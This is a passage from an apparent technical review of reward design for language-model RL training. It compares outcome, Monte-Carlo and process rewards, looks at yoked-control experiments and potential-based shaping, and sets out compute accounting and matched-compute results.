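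The simulator doesn't reproduce the gain that *Spurious Rewards* found from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Putting Shao and colleagues' gains after 300 updates into the identity gives a null term of 21.4 points, an elicitation term of 5.7 and a reward-design term of 2.0, but the simulator's null term never exceeds 0.3 points. (Shao and colleagues took majority answers from the starting model, whereas Gao takes the majority of each current group.) Gao's two "re-audits" of published results are also simulator runs with prior strengths chosen to resemble Qwen and Llama, not new analyses of the original experiments.

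The evidence from real models is slight. In one check, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave six answers to each of 24 GSM8K problems. It was right in 35% of single answers and 46% of majority votes, and 71% of problems had at least one right answer among the six. These figures describe selecting answers, not training on a reward. Gao later added short GRPO runs, with 80 updates and a test of 50 problems:

| Model | No update | Random | Majority answer | True |
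|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 44% | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 50% | 48% | 46% | 52% |

Gao interprets the elicitation terms, +4 points for Qwen and −2 for Llama, as the sign change the simulator predicts, but they amount to two problems gained and one lost. Gao also says Llama has the weaker prior, although it started with the higher accuracy. The four-arm design is useful, but tests of its main prediction on real models will need far more problems and seeds.

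### Giving one copy another copy's rewards

A random reward differs from a real one in how often the model receives it and how that frequency changes during training. Psychologists solved a similar problem with the *yoked* design. In a classic experiment on learned helplessness, one dog could end electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its partner received the same number of shocks, of the same duration, but had no control over them. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, applied the design to identical copies of one model, which avoids the individual differences found between two animals.

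In the first experiment, copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they chose A or B twice. The *contingent* copy received a reward with probability 0.9 after "B, then A" and 0.1 after anything else. The *yoked* copy paired with it received the same rewards in the same order, regardless of its own choices. Both received a small penalty for choosing B first, to mimic the effort of pressing the panel. Training lasted 64 updates of eight games each.

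Schulz then kept only the weights and measured how fast each copy learned a new version of the game. A copy's gain was its average performance over several checks during 32 updates, minus its performance at the start. The contingent copies gained 4.02 percentage points more than their twins, with a 95% interval of 2.76 to 5.16. They gained more in all eight pairs, so a sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.0078, the smallest possible with eight pairs. Both groups ended close to the maximum, so they differed in learning speed and not in final performance.

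The effect was similar across eight more starting checkpoints, at 3.02 points, and was 3.90 points in the larger Qwen3-1.7B. Schulz also trained reference copies that learned nothing from rewards. The contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, while the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with an interval that included zero. The effect therefore came mostly from the benefit of having control over the rewards, with little harm from lacking it.

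However, the contingent copies chose "B, then A" in 4,039 of 4,096 games and their yoked twins in 634, so the contingent copies might have benefited from practicing a consistent answer. Other copies that Schulz trained on the contingent copies' answers, without the individual rewards, gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, which was most of the 3.81-point benefit.

The second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance, so that both copies in each of 16 pairs trained on the same answers in the same order. Every update contained eight games, two of them with the answer "B, then A", and each copy received two rewards. The contingent copy always received them for "B, then A", while the other copy received them in two games picked without regard to the answers. No choice carried a penalty. On a new task with three options and three turns, the contingent copies gained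 8.67 points more than the other copies over the first eight updates, with an interval of 7.71 to 9.45, and did better in all 16 pairs.

Neither the answers nor the number of rewards can explain that result, which leaves the pairing of rewards with answers. This pairing made the contingent copy's rewards depend on its answers, and it also made them push the copy in the same direction at every update. Schulz leaves open which of the two matters. The experiments used small models, trained only part of their weights and tested simple games, so they provide little evidence about the size of any such effect in mathematical reasoning.

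The design could transfer to RLVR, but the yoked run should see the same prompts as its partner and sample its solutions with different random numbers. Otherwise the two runs could write identical solutions, and the borrowed rewards would be perfectly accurate for as long as they did. With this precaution, the yoked run would have as many tied groups as its partner and advantages of the same size, but those advantages would not be reliably linked to correctness.

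### Dense rewards that preserve the best policy

A dense reward can change what the policy learns to aim for as well as how quickly it learns. *Potential-based shaping* makes it possible to add intermediate rewards without changing the goal. Let $h_t$ be the partial solution after step $t$ of $H$, and let the *potential* $\Phi(h_t)$ be any fixed score of it. The experimenter keeps the outcome reward $R$ and adds the change in potential to each step:

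$$F_t = \Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

Adding these terms from step $t$ to the end gives

$$\sum_{u=t}^{H} F_u = [\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})] + \dots + [\Phi(h_H) - \Phi(h_{H-1})] = \Phi(h_H) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

because every potential in between appears once with each sign. If the potential of a finished solution is zero, the total from step $t$ onward is $R - \Phi(h_{t-1})$. The subtracted term depends only on what the policy had already written, so every possible next step loses the same amount. The step that leads to the highest expected outcome is still the best one.

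If the potentials in the baker's problem are the Monte-Carlo values 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, with zero for a finished solution, the solution with an error in the last step again receives a total of −0.25. A solution with the same first two steps and a correct division receives +0.25, +0.25 and 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, a total of +0.75. The correct solution's total is higher by 1, the same difference as under the outcome reward alone.

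The guarantee applies to the sum of the rewards from each step onward. Suppose the potential is 0.1 times the number of lines written so far, and drops to zero when the solution ends. A longer solution earns more reward along the way but loses all of it at the end. If the training algorithm credits each line only with its own +0.1, it will still encourage padding. Crediting steps individually is safe when the potential is the current policy's true chance of success, because the change in potential then measures how much the step helped. Monte-Carlo rewards estimate that chance, with some error.

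Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, used shaping as a control in a task where they could calculate the best policy exactly. An agent has to identify a hidden target. It can call tools that return noisy clues, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer, so it must decide which tools to use and when to stop. The best policy plans several calls ahead, while a simpler policy, the knowledge gradient, considers only the value of the next call.

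They trained small Transformers from scratch with five seeds per reward and compared the models' choices with those of the best policy and the knowledge gradient. Models with the outcome reward came closest to the best policy, while models with a process reward for immediate progress came closest to the knowledge gradient. A third group received the outcome reward with potential-based shaping, including a deliberate distortion of the intermediate rewards that canceled out in the sum. These models stayed close to the best policy. Whether intermediate rewards made the models short-sighted depended on whether the rewards preserved the order of the choices.

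Another experiment varied how much later progress counted toward the credit for each step, from none (0) to all (1). Between 0.50 and 0.70, the models' choices switched from resembling the knowledge gradient to resembling the best policy. From 0.95 upward, the process reward no longer favored a wrong choice in any test situation, and giving more credit for later progress barely changed the models.

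Wu, Wang and Yao then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same task, described in ordinary language. The contrast between the outcome reward and the short-sighted process reward remained, even with new wordings. They did not include the shaped reward in that experiment, so their evidence for it as a control comes only from the small Transformers. The mathematical guarantee covers only the best possible policy, so a policy that stops training earlier may do better or worse with shaping than without it.

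## Counting the compute that dense rewards use

The controls in the previous section can show which property of a reward produces a gain, but not how much compute the gain requires. A dense reward can make each update use several times as much compute. Two arms that use different amounts of compute per update cannot match on updates, tokens and training time all at once.

Singh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct until each run had generated 12.25 million tokens. Averaged over twelve seeds, GRPO with only the outcome reward made 599 updates in 0.43 hours. Runs with a Monte-Carlo reward, which samples four continuations at each cut, made 50 updates in 0.14 hours with the same number of tokens. The table uses these averages to show how much compute the Monte-Carlo arm would use as a multiple of the outcome-only arm's.

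| Quantity the arms share | Updates | Generated tokens | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 1 | 12 | 3.8 |
| Generated tokens | 0.08 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Training time | 0.26 | 3.2 | 1 |

The multiples are approximate, because solutions change length during training and the cost of an update changes with them.

An experimenter has to pick one row before training starts, and the choice depends on the question. Equal updates suit a question about the quality of the signal, and equal GPU time suits a laboratory that rents its hardware. The chosen budget also sets the stopping rule. In *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026), for example, training stops when a run has used a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so methods that need more operations per update get fewer updates. Logging the other quantities at every evaluation lets readers redo the comparison in another unit.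 In Singh and colleagues' runs, which method does better depends on the unit, as the next section describes.

### The compute ledger

The cost of a training run has three entries:

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{generation}} + C_{\text{update}} + C_{\text{reward}}$$

Papers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations to read or write one token. Training on a token takes about $6N$, with $2N$ for reading it and $4N$ for computing how to adjust the weights. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore counts $8N$ for each token that the policy writes and then trains on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts $10N$ because its version of GRPO also runs every solution through a reference model, a frozen copy used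 to keep the policy from drifting too far.

Generation includes every solution the policy writes, even those it never trains on. Some algorithms discard groups whose solutions tie. If 66% of groups tie, as in the earlier example with four solutions per prompt, the policy generates about 2.9 groups for each one it keeps. *Divergent Paths* (2026) drops such groups when training an agent with 8 billion parameters, and generation takes 89% of the operations. At the rates above, the agent processes about 24 tokens during generation, including text it only reads, for every token it trains on.

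The update entry covers the training pass and any reference model. If the algorithm makes several passes over the same solutions, each pass counts.

Computing rewards can take a negligible share of training time or a large one. *SAPO* (2026) added a step-level reward to the training of a recommendation model, and computing it took 0.54 seconds of an 85-second update. PRIME, which keeps training its reward model alongside the policy, takes much longer. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one training step took 1,068 seconds with PRIME and 272 with GRPO. PRIME spent 475 seconds on rewards and advantages and 382 on updating weights, compared with 0.07 and 76 for GRPO.

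Monte-Carlo continuations also belong under reward evaluation, because the outcome-only arm doesn't use them. Listing them under generation would give the same total but hide how much compute the reward uses.

Some published counts leave out whole entries. *Planner-R1* (2025) counts only the operations in the weight updates, because its training software doesn't report the rest. This covers 75% of the compute in an outcome-only run at $8N$ per token. It would cover only 21% for the Monte-Carlo reward in the next example, and the two arms would seem to use the same compute per update.

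### The price of four continuations per cut

Suppose a solution has length $L$ and the experimenter cuts it at five evenly spaced points. A continuation from the first cut still has five-sixths of the solution to write, one from the second cut has four-sixths, and so on. One continuation from each cut adds

$$\left(\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{3}{6} + \tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\right)L = 2.5L$$

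Four continuations per cut add $10L$ tokens to the original solution's $L$, so the continuations account for 10/11, or 91%, of all generated tokens. The share is 83% with two continuations per cut and 71% with one. Singh and colleagues measured 91%, 83% and 70%.

The calculation assumes that continuations are on average as long as the rest of the original solution, and that every solution reaches all five cuts. In general, $k$ continuations at each of $m$ evenly spaced cuts add about $km/2$ solution lengths. *VinePPO* (2024) samples nine continuations at every reasoning step by default. For a ten-step solution, which has nine cuts between steps, that would add about 40 solution lengths.

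The reward increases the number of operations by a smaller factor than the number of tokens, because the policy generates the continuations but doesn't train on them. For each token of the original solution, generation takes $2N$ operations, the update takes $6N$ and the continuations take $10 \times 2N = 20N$. The total is $28N$, which is 3.5 times the $8N$ of the outcome-only arm, while the number of tokens is 11 times as high.

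### A 7B reward model scoring a 3B policy

A PRM generates no solution text, so a token count would treat it as free. Suppose a policy with 3 billion parameters learns from the scores of a PRM with 7 billion. Using 2 operations per parameter for each token generated or scored and 6 for each token trained on, each solution token costs:

| Entry | Operations per token | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
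| Generation by the policy | 2 × 3 = 6 billion | 16% |
| Policy update | 6 × 3 = 18 billion | 47% |
| Scoring by the PRM | 2 × 7 = 14 billion | 37% |

Without the PRM, the total would be 24 billion operations instead of 38 billion. The compute used for 100 outcome-only updates would therefore be enough for 63 updates with the PRM.

These shares leave out the prompts and assume that the policy trains once on every token, that there is no reference model, and that the PRM scores all the steps in one pass. With a policy of 1.5 billion parameters, the PRM's share rises to 54%. If inefficient code made the PRM reread a ten-step solution from the beginning to score each step, the PRM would process 5.5 times as many tokens, and its share for the 3B policy would be 76%.

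### Tokens, operations, GPU-hours and elapsed time

| Unit | Advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Exact, and independent of hardware | PRM scoring and other work that writes no text |
| Floating-point operations | Put models of different sizes on one scale | Idle or poorly used hardware |
| GPU-hours | Close to the actual bill | Whether other hardware or code would give the same result |
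| Elapsed time | Shows how long a researcher has to wait | How many GPUs were running |

Dense rewards can lengthen training even when they require no extra tokens. *GRAIL* (2026) gives tokens different credit by measuring how strongly each one influences the model, which takes an extra backward pass. Over 200 updates, it took 49% to 60% longer than GRPO, depending on the model. Singh and colleagues' learned critic, which predicts the value of a partial solution instead of sampling continuations, added 23% to 24% to training time.

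Continuations have the opposite problem, because a token count exaggerates how long they take. Singh and colleagues timed each stage of training on H200 GPUs up to the same 12.25 million tokens:

| Reward | Writing solutions | Computing credit | Updating weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 604 s | 0 s | 940 s |
| Monte-Carlo, 4 continuations per cut | 53 s | 357 s | 80 s |
| Monte-Carlo, 1 continuation per cut | 168 s | 292 s | 261 s |

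Dividing by the number of tokens gives about 32 microseconds per token in the four continuations. A solution token in the outcome-only run takes 49 microseconds to generate and 77 to train on, about four times as long in total.

The main reason is that continuations need no training pass. They also use the GPU more efficiently, because a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory to write the next token, and one reading can serve every text in the batch. Each of these updates uses 64 solutions but up to 1,280 continuations, so each reading can produce far more tokens when the GPU is writing continuations. The advantage disappears if the policy also trains on the continuations. When Singh and colleagues tried this on A100 GPUs with two continuations per cut, the weight update took 45 seconds per iteration, compared with 6 seconds for outcome-only GRPO.

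The relative compute time of a reward thus depends on how fast the system generates text and how fast it trains. In the timings above, an update with four continuations per cut takes 3.8 times as long as an outcome-only update. That ratio would fall to about 2.7 if generation were twice as fast, or rise to 5.0 if training were twice as fast. If one Monte-Carlo update taught the model as much as three outcome-only updates, it would save time on the system with faster generation but take longer on the one with faster training. The relative time also depends on model size. *VinePPO* compares its method with PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict values. It reports that its iterations took up to five times as long as PPO's for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, but only up to twice as long for one with 7 billion. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner on both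 models.

Elapsed time can also depend on how heavily other people are using a shared service. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model annotates the agent's steps through an online service. An update took 1,259 seconds while the service was congested. In a later test, it took 512 seconds with the service and 506 with a smaller annotator on a local GPU. The number of annotation calls per update also fell during training, from about 116 to 14, because the method annotated only failed attempts and the agent failed less often. Timing only the first few updates would therefore overstate how much time the reward adds over a whole run.

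GPU-hours and elapsed time can diverge when runs share hardware. When three training runs used Ding and colleagues' PRM server at once, an update took 84.0 seconds, 3.2 seconds longer than with one run. Sharing cut each run's portion of the server's GPU-hours by about 65%.

### Costs paid once

Step labels and the training of a PRM need their own line in the ledger, because several runs can share their cost:

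$$C_{\text{per run}} = C_{\text{total}} + \frac{C_{\text{once}}}{U}$$

where $U$ is the number of runs.

Labeling steps by hand takes more work as solutions get longer. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that outcome labels avoid this, since each solution needs only one, and a program can supply it when the answer is known. The 800,000 human labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* cover 75,000 solutions, or about 11 labels per solution.

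Labeling steps with sampled continuations instead of people replaces labor with compute. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) estimates that compute from solutions that average 8.8 steps and 625 tokens. Eight continuations per step, each half a solution long on average, come to about 22,000 tokens per solution. At that rate, the 860,000 Monte-Carlo-labeled samples in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would have taken about 19 billion tokens, enough for more than 1,500 of Singh and colleagues' training runs.

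Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, report that collecting step labels this way took 38.8 times as many operations as training an outcome reward model. Their alternative trains a reward model only on whole-solution labels and defines the reward through a ratio of probabilities. The score of step $y_t$ is then

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

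where $\pi_\theta$ is the reward model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, $y_{<t}$ is the solution up to that step and $\beta$ is a constant. This removes the cost of step labels but doubles the cost of scoring, because both models have to read each solution. Yuan and colleagues found that they could sometimes omit the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy.

Training the PRM also takes compute. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that training a standard 8-billion-parameter PRM for one pass over the data takes about 24 hours on four H100 GPUs, or about 96 GPU-hours. Ignoring the difference between GPU types, that equals more than 200 of Singh and colleagues' outcome-only runs. Spread over 50 runs, it would add about 1.9 GPU-hours to each run of 0.43 GPU-hours. For a single run of 1,000 GPU-hours, it would add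 less than 10%.

The argument for spreading the cost is that a PRM can be reused. Charging the full cost to the first run would make the PRM look like a bad investment, just as a new GPU would if a laboratory charged it to one experiment. But $U$ is a forecast. A PRM may become less reliable when the policy starts to write solutions unlike those the PRM learned from, and a new subject may require new labels. The money could also have gone to the outcome-only arm, for example for worked solutions or a search for a better learning rate.

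A paper can avoid guessing $U$ by reporting the full one-off compute and the number of runs needed to recover it. Reuse recovers that compute only if the PRM saves some on each run. For example, if the PRM saved 5 GPU-hours per run at equal accuracy, it would take about 20 runs to recover the 96 GPU-hours spent on it.

*Range-GRPO* (2026) reports the time spent preparing a reward model separately from training time. Its own method trained for 16.3 hours on four GPUs. UARM, a competing method, trained for about as long on five GPUs and needed another 2.6 hours to prepare its reward model, for a total of 19.0 hours. UARM therefore took longer overall and used more GPU-hours.

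Stored solutions can also take some one-off compute to produce. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calculates that finding a correct solution after $R$ attempts of $D$ tokens takes $2RND$ operations. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, finding a solution takes $200ND$ operations on average, while writing one solution and training on it takes $8ND$.

### Five reward systems at fixed operation budgets

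In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied the three-part ledger to GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5 models on math problems, with two solutions per prompt. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Within each of three operation budgets, they varied the size of the added matrices and adjusted the number of updates to keep total operations roughly constant.

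The paper compares five reward systems for a 3B policy. The sparse reward checks only the answer, the structured reward adds points for format, and the dense reward gives partial credit for numerical closeness. A proxy PRM imitates step scores with a signal that the paper describes as inexpensive, and the last system uses a real 7B PRM. Each system had 27 runs, one for each combination of three budgets and nine matrix sizes.

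Wilhelm and Kao report the share of operations that went to policy updates in the run with the highest training reward. It was about 0.72 for the three rule-based rewards, 0.45 for the proxy PRM and 0.44 for the real PRM. They caution that the lower share does not mean a policy needs less learning when trained with a PRM.

Most of the shift follows from the accounting formula. Wilhelm and Kao count a LoRA update as slightly more than 85% of a full update, or about 5.1 operations per parameter instead of 6. The update share is then 5.1/7.1 ≈ 0.72 without a reward model and 15.3/35.3 ≈ 0.43 with the 7B PRM. Changing the size of the added matrices barely affects either figure, so almost any run would have had a similar share, however well it performed.

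It is also unclear whether the five systems had equal compute budgets. The published schedule sets the number of updates based on the sizes of the policy and the added matrices, with no reduction to offset the PRM's compute. If the PRM runs followed this schedule, they used about two-thirds more operations than the rule-based runs.

Even with that possible advantage, the PRM scored only slightly higher. The table gives each system's best pass@1, averaged over 250 problems from GSM8K and 250 from MATH-500.

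| Reward system | Best pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Real PRM | 0.714 |
| Sparse | 0.708 |
| Proxy PRM | 0.708 |
| Dense | 0.702 |
| Structured | 0.698 |

The top and bottom scores differ by 8 problems out of 500, or 1.6 points, and the real PRM beats the sparse reward by 3 problems. At this accuracy, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Five equally good models, each tested on its own 500 problems, would differ by almost 5 points from best to worst on average. Using the same problems for all five reduces that noise, but variation between training runs adds to it, and Wilhelm and Kao list "limited seeds" among their limitations. Picking the best of several settings for each reward also raises the scores by chance. The results give no reason to use the PRM in this setup, but the experiment could easily have missed a true advantage of two or three points.

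## Experiments that give each reward the same compute

Singh and colleagues designed their studies to detect differences of a few points. They trained six small models in 1,668 runs, which took 1,468 GPU-hours, and compared rewards at equal updates, equal tokens and equal training time.

### Models, budget and preregistered plans

Most of the dense-reward runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 562 MATH problems from the two hardest levels, all with numeric answers. Each update used eight prompts with eight solutions each and took one optimizer step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Singh and colleagues based the token budget on the reward that used the most compute, a Monte-Carlo reward with four continuations at each of five cuts. They measured how many tokens it generated per update and multiplied by 48, which gave 12.25 million after rounding up. They tested each model 16 times during training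 and compared the arms in pairs that shared a seed.

They preregistered each study, usually with an equivalence margin of ±2 points. They call a result primary if it was in the plan and is corrected for multiple comparisons, secondary if it was in the plan but is not corrected, and exploratory if it was not in the plan. The plans are in the project's own repository, so readers have to rely on file dates to check when they were written. Of the 34 plans, 27 were last changed before the first main training run, and six others had only their comments changed after it.

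The equal-update comparisons and most of the equal-time ones are exploratory, because Singh and colleagues planned the runs for a comparison at equal tokens. Only the study of longer solutions, described below, had equal training time as its primary comparison.

### One reward under three budgets

In the first study, with five seeds per arm, the Monte-Carlo reward led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points after 50 updates (95% interval 1.0 to 2.1). The primary result was the comparison at equal tokens, where the Monte-Carlo reward trailed by 14.3 points (12.7 to 16.0) because outcome-only GRPO had made 584 updates by then.

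Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment on twelve new seeds and added versions that use less compute, with one and two continuations per cut. The table gives each version's accuracy minus that of outcome-only GRPO, in points. The equal-time column compares the arms when the Monte-Carlo run had used up its tokens.

| Continuations per cut | Updates made | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
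|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

Each of the three versions trailed in all twelve seeds, both at equal tokens and at equal time. Outcome-only GRPO reached 41.2% by the end of its token budget.

To match outcome-only GRPO, a Monte-Carlo update with four continuations per cut would have to improve the model as much as 12 outcome-only updates at equal tokens, or 3.8 at equal time. It fell far short of both. The untrained model scored about 22%. After 50 updates, accuracy had risen roughly 3.3 points with outcome-only GRPO and 4.3 with the Monte-Carlo reward. If accuracy rises about linearly over this stretch, one Monte-Carlo update improved the model as much as about 1.3 outcome-only updates.

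Using one continuation per cut instead of four hardly weakens each update, because random error in the continuations accounts for only about 4% of the update's mean squared size. Most of the savings therefore come with little loss, but even one continuation per cut uses most of the tokens.

The deficit at equal tokens also appeared in Qwen3 models, where it was 8.0 points with 0.6 billion parameters, 9.1 with 1.7 billion and 10.0 with 4 billion. In training on GSM8K, it was 9.8 points. Each figure comes from three seeds.

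### Learned values, PRM scores and repeated steps

Singh and colleagues' learned critic does not use continuations. It is a linear model, refitted at every update, that predicts success from the policy's internal activations. They tested two forms of it on 24 fresh seeds. The form that credits each segment with the change in predicted value ended 0.4 points behind outcome-only GRPO (−1.2 to +0.3). The form that subtracts the predicted value from the final reward ended 0.7 points ahead (+0.2 to +1.2).

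Both results lie within the ±2-point margin. The 0.7-point lead is statistically significant but a weak reason to use the critic, because it appeared only at the final test and an interval that also resamples the test problems includes zero. At equal training time, both forms trailed, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. The critic also estimated the values of partial solutions poorly. Its reported errors imply that it explained about a quarter of the variation in those values, compared with 87% for four continuations.

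Pilots with three seeds tested whether taking several optimizer steps on each batch would make better use of the compute-intensive samples. Using four steps instead of one raised the Monte-Carlo reward's accuracy from 26.0% to 33.7% but lowered outcome-only GRPO's from 40.8% to 34.9%. The Monte-Carlo reward with four steps was still 7.1 points behind outcome-only GRPO with one.

Another pilot used a frozen 7B PRM with a conversion rule adapted from *DeepSeekMath*. The policy stopped boxing its answers, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%, or 4.0% with the outcome reward added. When the same PRM supplied only a baseline to subtract from the outcome reward, accuracy stayed within 2 points of ordinary GRPO. The conversion rule mattered more than the PRM, as it had in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

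### Longer solutions and more training time

The equal-time comparisons above end when the Monte-Carlo runs do, so they can't show whether those runs would have caught up later. They also used a 380-token limit, which cut off most of the initial solutions. A preregistered study with eight seeds addressed both problems. It raised the limit to 768 tokens, which cut off only 20% of the initial solutions, and rewarded only boxed answers. Every arm trained for longer than the 1.29 hours that outcome-only GRPO needed to generate its budget of 17 million tokens.

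Two of the four dense-reward variants are based on published methods. The variant modeled on *VinePPO* assigns credit using only changes in Monte-Carlo value and takes four optimizer steps per batch. *Continuation reuse* also trains on the continuations, as the tree-search methods SPO-tree and TreeRL do. The table shows each variant's accuracy minus that of outcome-only GRPO, in points.

| Variant | At 1.29 hours | 95% interval | At equal tokens |
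|---|---|---|---|
| Monte-Carlo, 4 continuations per cut | −3.3 | −4.3 to −2.4 | −6.6 |
| Monte-Carlo, 1 continuation per cut | −1.1 | −2.8 to +0.5 | −4.2 |
| VinePPO-style | −1.1 | −1.7 to −0.4 | −3.0 |
| Continuation reuse | −5.2 | −6.3 to −4.1 | −4.6 |

No variant beat outcome-only GRPO, which rose from 36.1% to 46.7%. The result for one continuation per cut is inconclusive because the interval includes both a small lead and a deficit of almost three points. The VinePPO-style variant is within the ±2-point margin, although it trailed in seven of eight seeds.

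The VinePPO-style variant also shows how much the result depends on when training stops. It improved fastest at first. After 0.52 hours, when it reached 17 million tokens, it was level with outcome-only GRPO (+0.3 points, −0.8 to +1.5), so a comparison that stopped there would have shown a tie. Its accuracy then leveled off near 45% while outcome-only GRPO kept improving.

### What a gradient test can predict

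Training runs are expensive, so researchers sometimes vet a reward by checking whether its update points in a direction that would raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues tested how well two such checks predict the outcome of training.

Their *alignment* test examines what a dense reward adds to outcome-only GRPO. An outcome-only update is a weighted sum of vectors, one for each solution. A dense reward can also add a component that no reweighting of those vectors could produce. The test measures the cosine between this component and the corresponding part of an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient. A cosine of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

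The Monte-Carlo reward's cosine averaged 0.84 over four tests and ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. Reweighting whole solutions also could not produce most of the update from the shuffled-reward control, but that update's cosine was −0.01. The real reward's alignment therefore depends on which segments receive the credit.

Alignment ignores noise, so the second test measures *efficiency*. Let $h$ be the gradient of expected accuracy and $u$ the update direction, which varies with the sampled solutions. If $L$ measures how sharply the gradient can change, a step of size $\eta$ gains on average about

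$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\langle u, h\rangle - \frac{L}{2}\,\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$$

The first term is the benefit of moving in a good direction and the second is the penalty for moving too far. The best step size is $\eta = \mathbb{E}\langle u, h\rangle / (L\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2)$, and the gain is then

$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}\langle u, h\rangle)^2}{2L\,\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2}$$

Efficiency is this quantity without the constant $2L$. Noise increases $\mathbb{E}\|u\|^2$, which lowers efficiency. Dividing efficiency by the number of tokens per update gives efficiency per token.

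With four continuations per cut, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. A second measurement gave per-token figures of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.15 for one, two and four continuations. Singh and colleagues predicted that the rewards would rank in this order after training and that all would trail outcome-only GRPO, and both predictions held. Continuation reuse with two continuations per cut was 3.7 times as efficient as outcome-only GRPO per update, but only 0.64 times as efficient per token.

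The tests were less successful at predicting the size of an effect. Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward with per-token efficiency $e$ would reach, after $t$ tokens, the accuracy that outcome-only GRPO reaches after $et$ tokens. This predicted accuracies of 35.9%, 31.9% and 27.5% for one, two and four continuations, but the actual accuracies were 34.3%, 29.9% and 26.3%. For the two forms of the critic, it predicted average leads of 2.0 and 0.9 points, but the actual leads were 0.2 and 0.0. Across all five rewards, the average overestimate was 0.8 to 1.8 points. An error of that size hardly matters for a reward that trails the baseline by 15 points, but it can account for the entire predicted gain of a reward that looks slightly better.

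### A well-aligned reward that made the model worse

A separate study compared the rewards after 32 updates, regardless of how much compute each used. It used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten times the rate in the matched-compute studies, and measured accuracy with greedy decoding. Singh and colleagues shifted the Monte-Carlo credits so that they averaged zero within each solution, scaled them, and added them to the GRPO advantage with weight $\alpha$.

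| Reward | Seeds | Change during training | Difference from outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 14 | +5.6 | |
| Monte-Carlo, α = 0.25 | 14 | +5.1 | −0.5 |
| Monte-Carlo, α = 0.5 | 14 | +5.2 | −0.4 |
| Monte-Carlo, α = 1 | 14 | +5.3 | −0.3 |
| Monte-Carlo, α = 4 | 6 | −4.9 | −10.5 |
| Monte-Carlo, α = 5 | 8 | −7.1 | −12.4 |
| Shuffled Monte-Carlo, α = 5 | 5 | +3.8 | −2.2 |

The differences are paired by seed, so they do not always equal the gap between two rows. At the three low weights, the Monte-Carlo reward was equivalent to the outcome reward within 3 points. That margin is more than half the 5.6 points that training added, so the result doesn't rule out a useful gain of about a point.

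At the highest weight, the reward did serious damage even though alignment stayed high. In checkpoints from one such run, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% while the cosine stayed between 0.97 and 1.00. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as in low-weight runs, and its choices became much more random.

The formula for the expected gain shows how this can happen. The cosine measures only the direction of a step, not its size. If the step is more than twice the best size, the penalty exceeds the benefit and accuracy falls, even when the direction is perfect. Singh and colleagues regard the rising randomness and divergence as consistent with optimizing the reward too hard, though they have not established the mechanism.

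A high weight also changes the balance between the two parts of the credit. A token in a correct solution might have an advantage of +1 and a Monte Carlo credit of −0.4. With α = 1 its total credit is +0.6, but with α = 5 it is −1, so the update makes the token less likely. If the −0.4 came from a few unlucky continuations, the high weight lets sampling error wrongly reverse the update. The alignment test may miss some of these errors because its reference gradient uses the same cuts and limited continuations.

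The shuffled credits did less damage than the real ones, perhaps because their random pushes partly cancel from one update to the next, whereas well-aligned credits keep pushing the same way. The two arms at α = 5 used different scaling rules, which could account for some of the gap. But at α = 4, where the rules matched, the real credits still did 7.4 points worse over five seeds.

Experiments with other models gave little sign of a benefit. In 43 dense-reward runs on Qwen2.5-7B, no setting had a higher average gain than the 21 points from the outcome reward. Two pilots on Phi-4 showed benefits of 9.3 and 8.0 points, but each used only one seed.

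### Studies in which dense rewards repaid their cost

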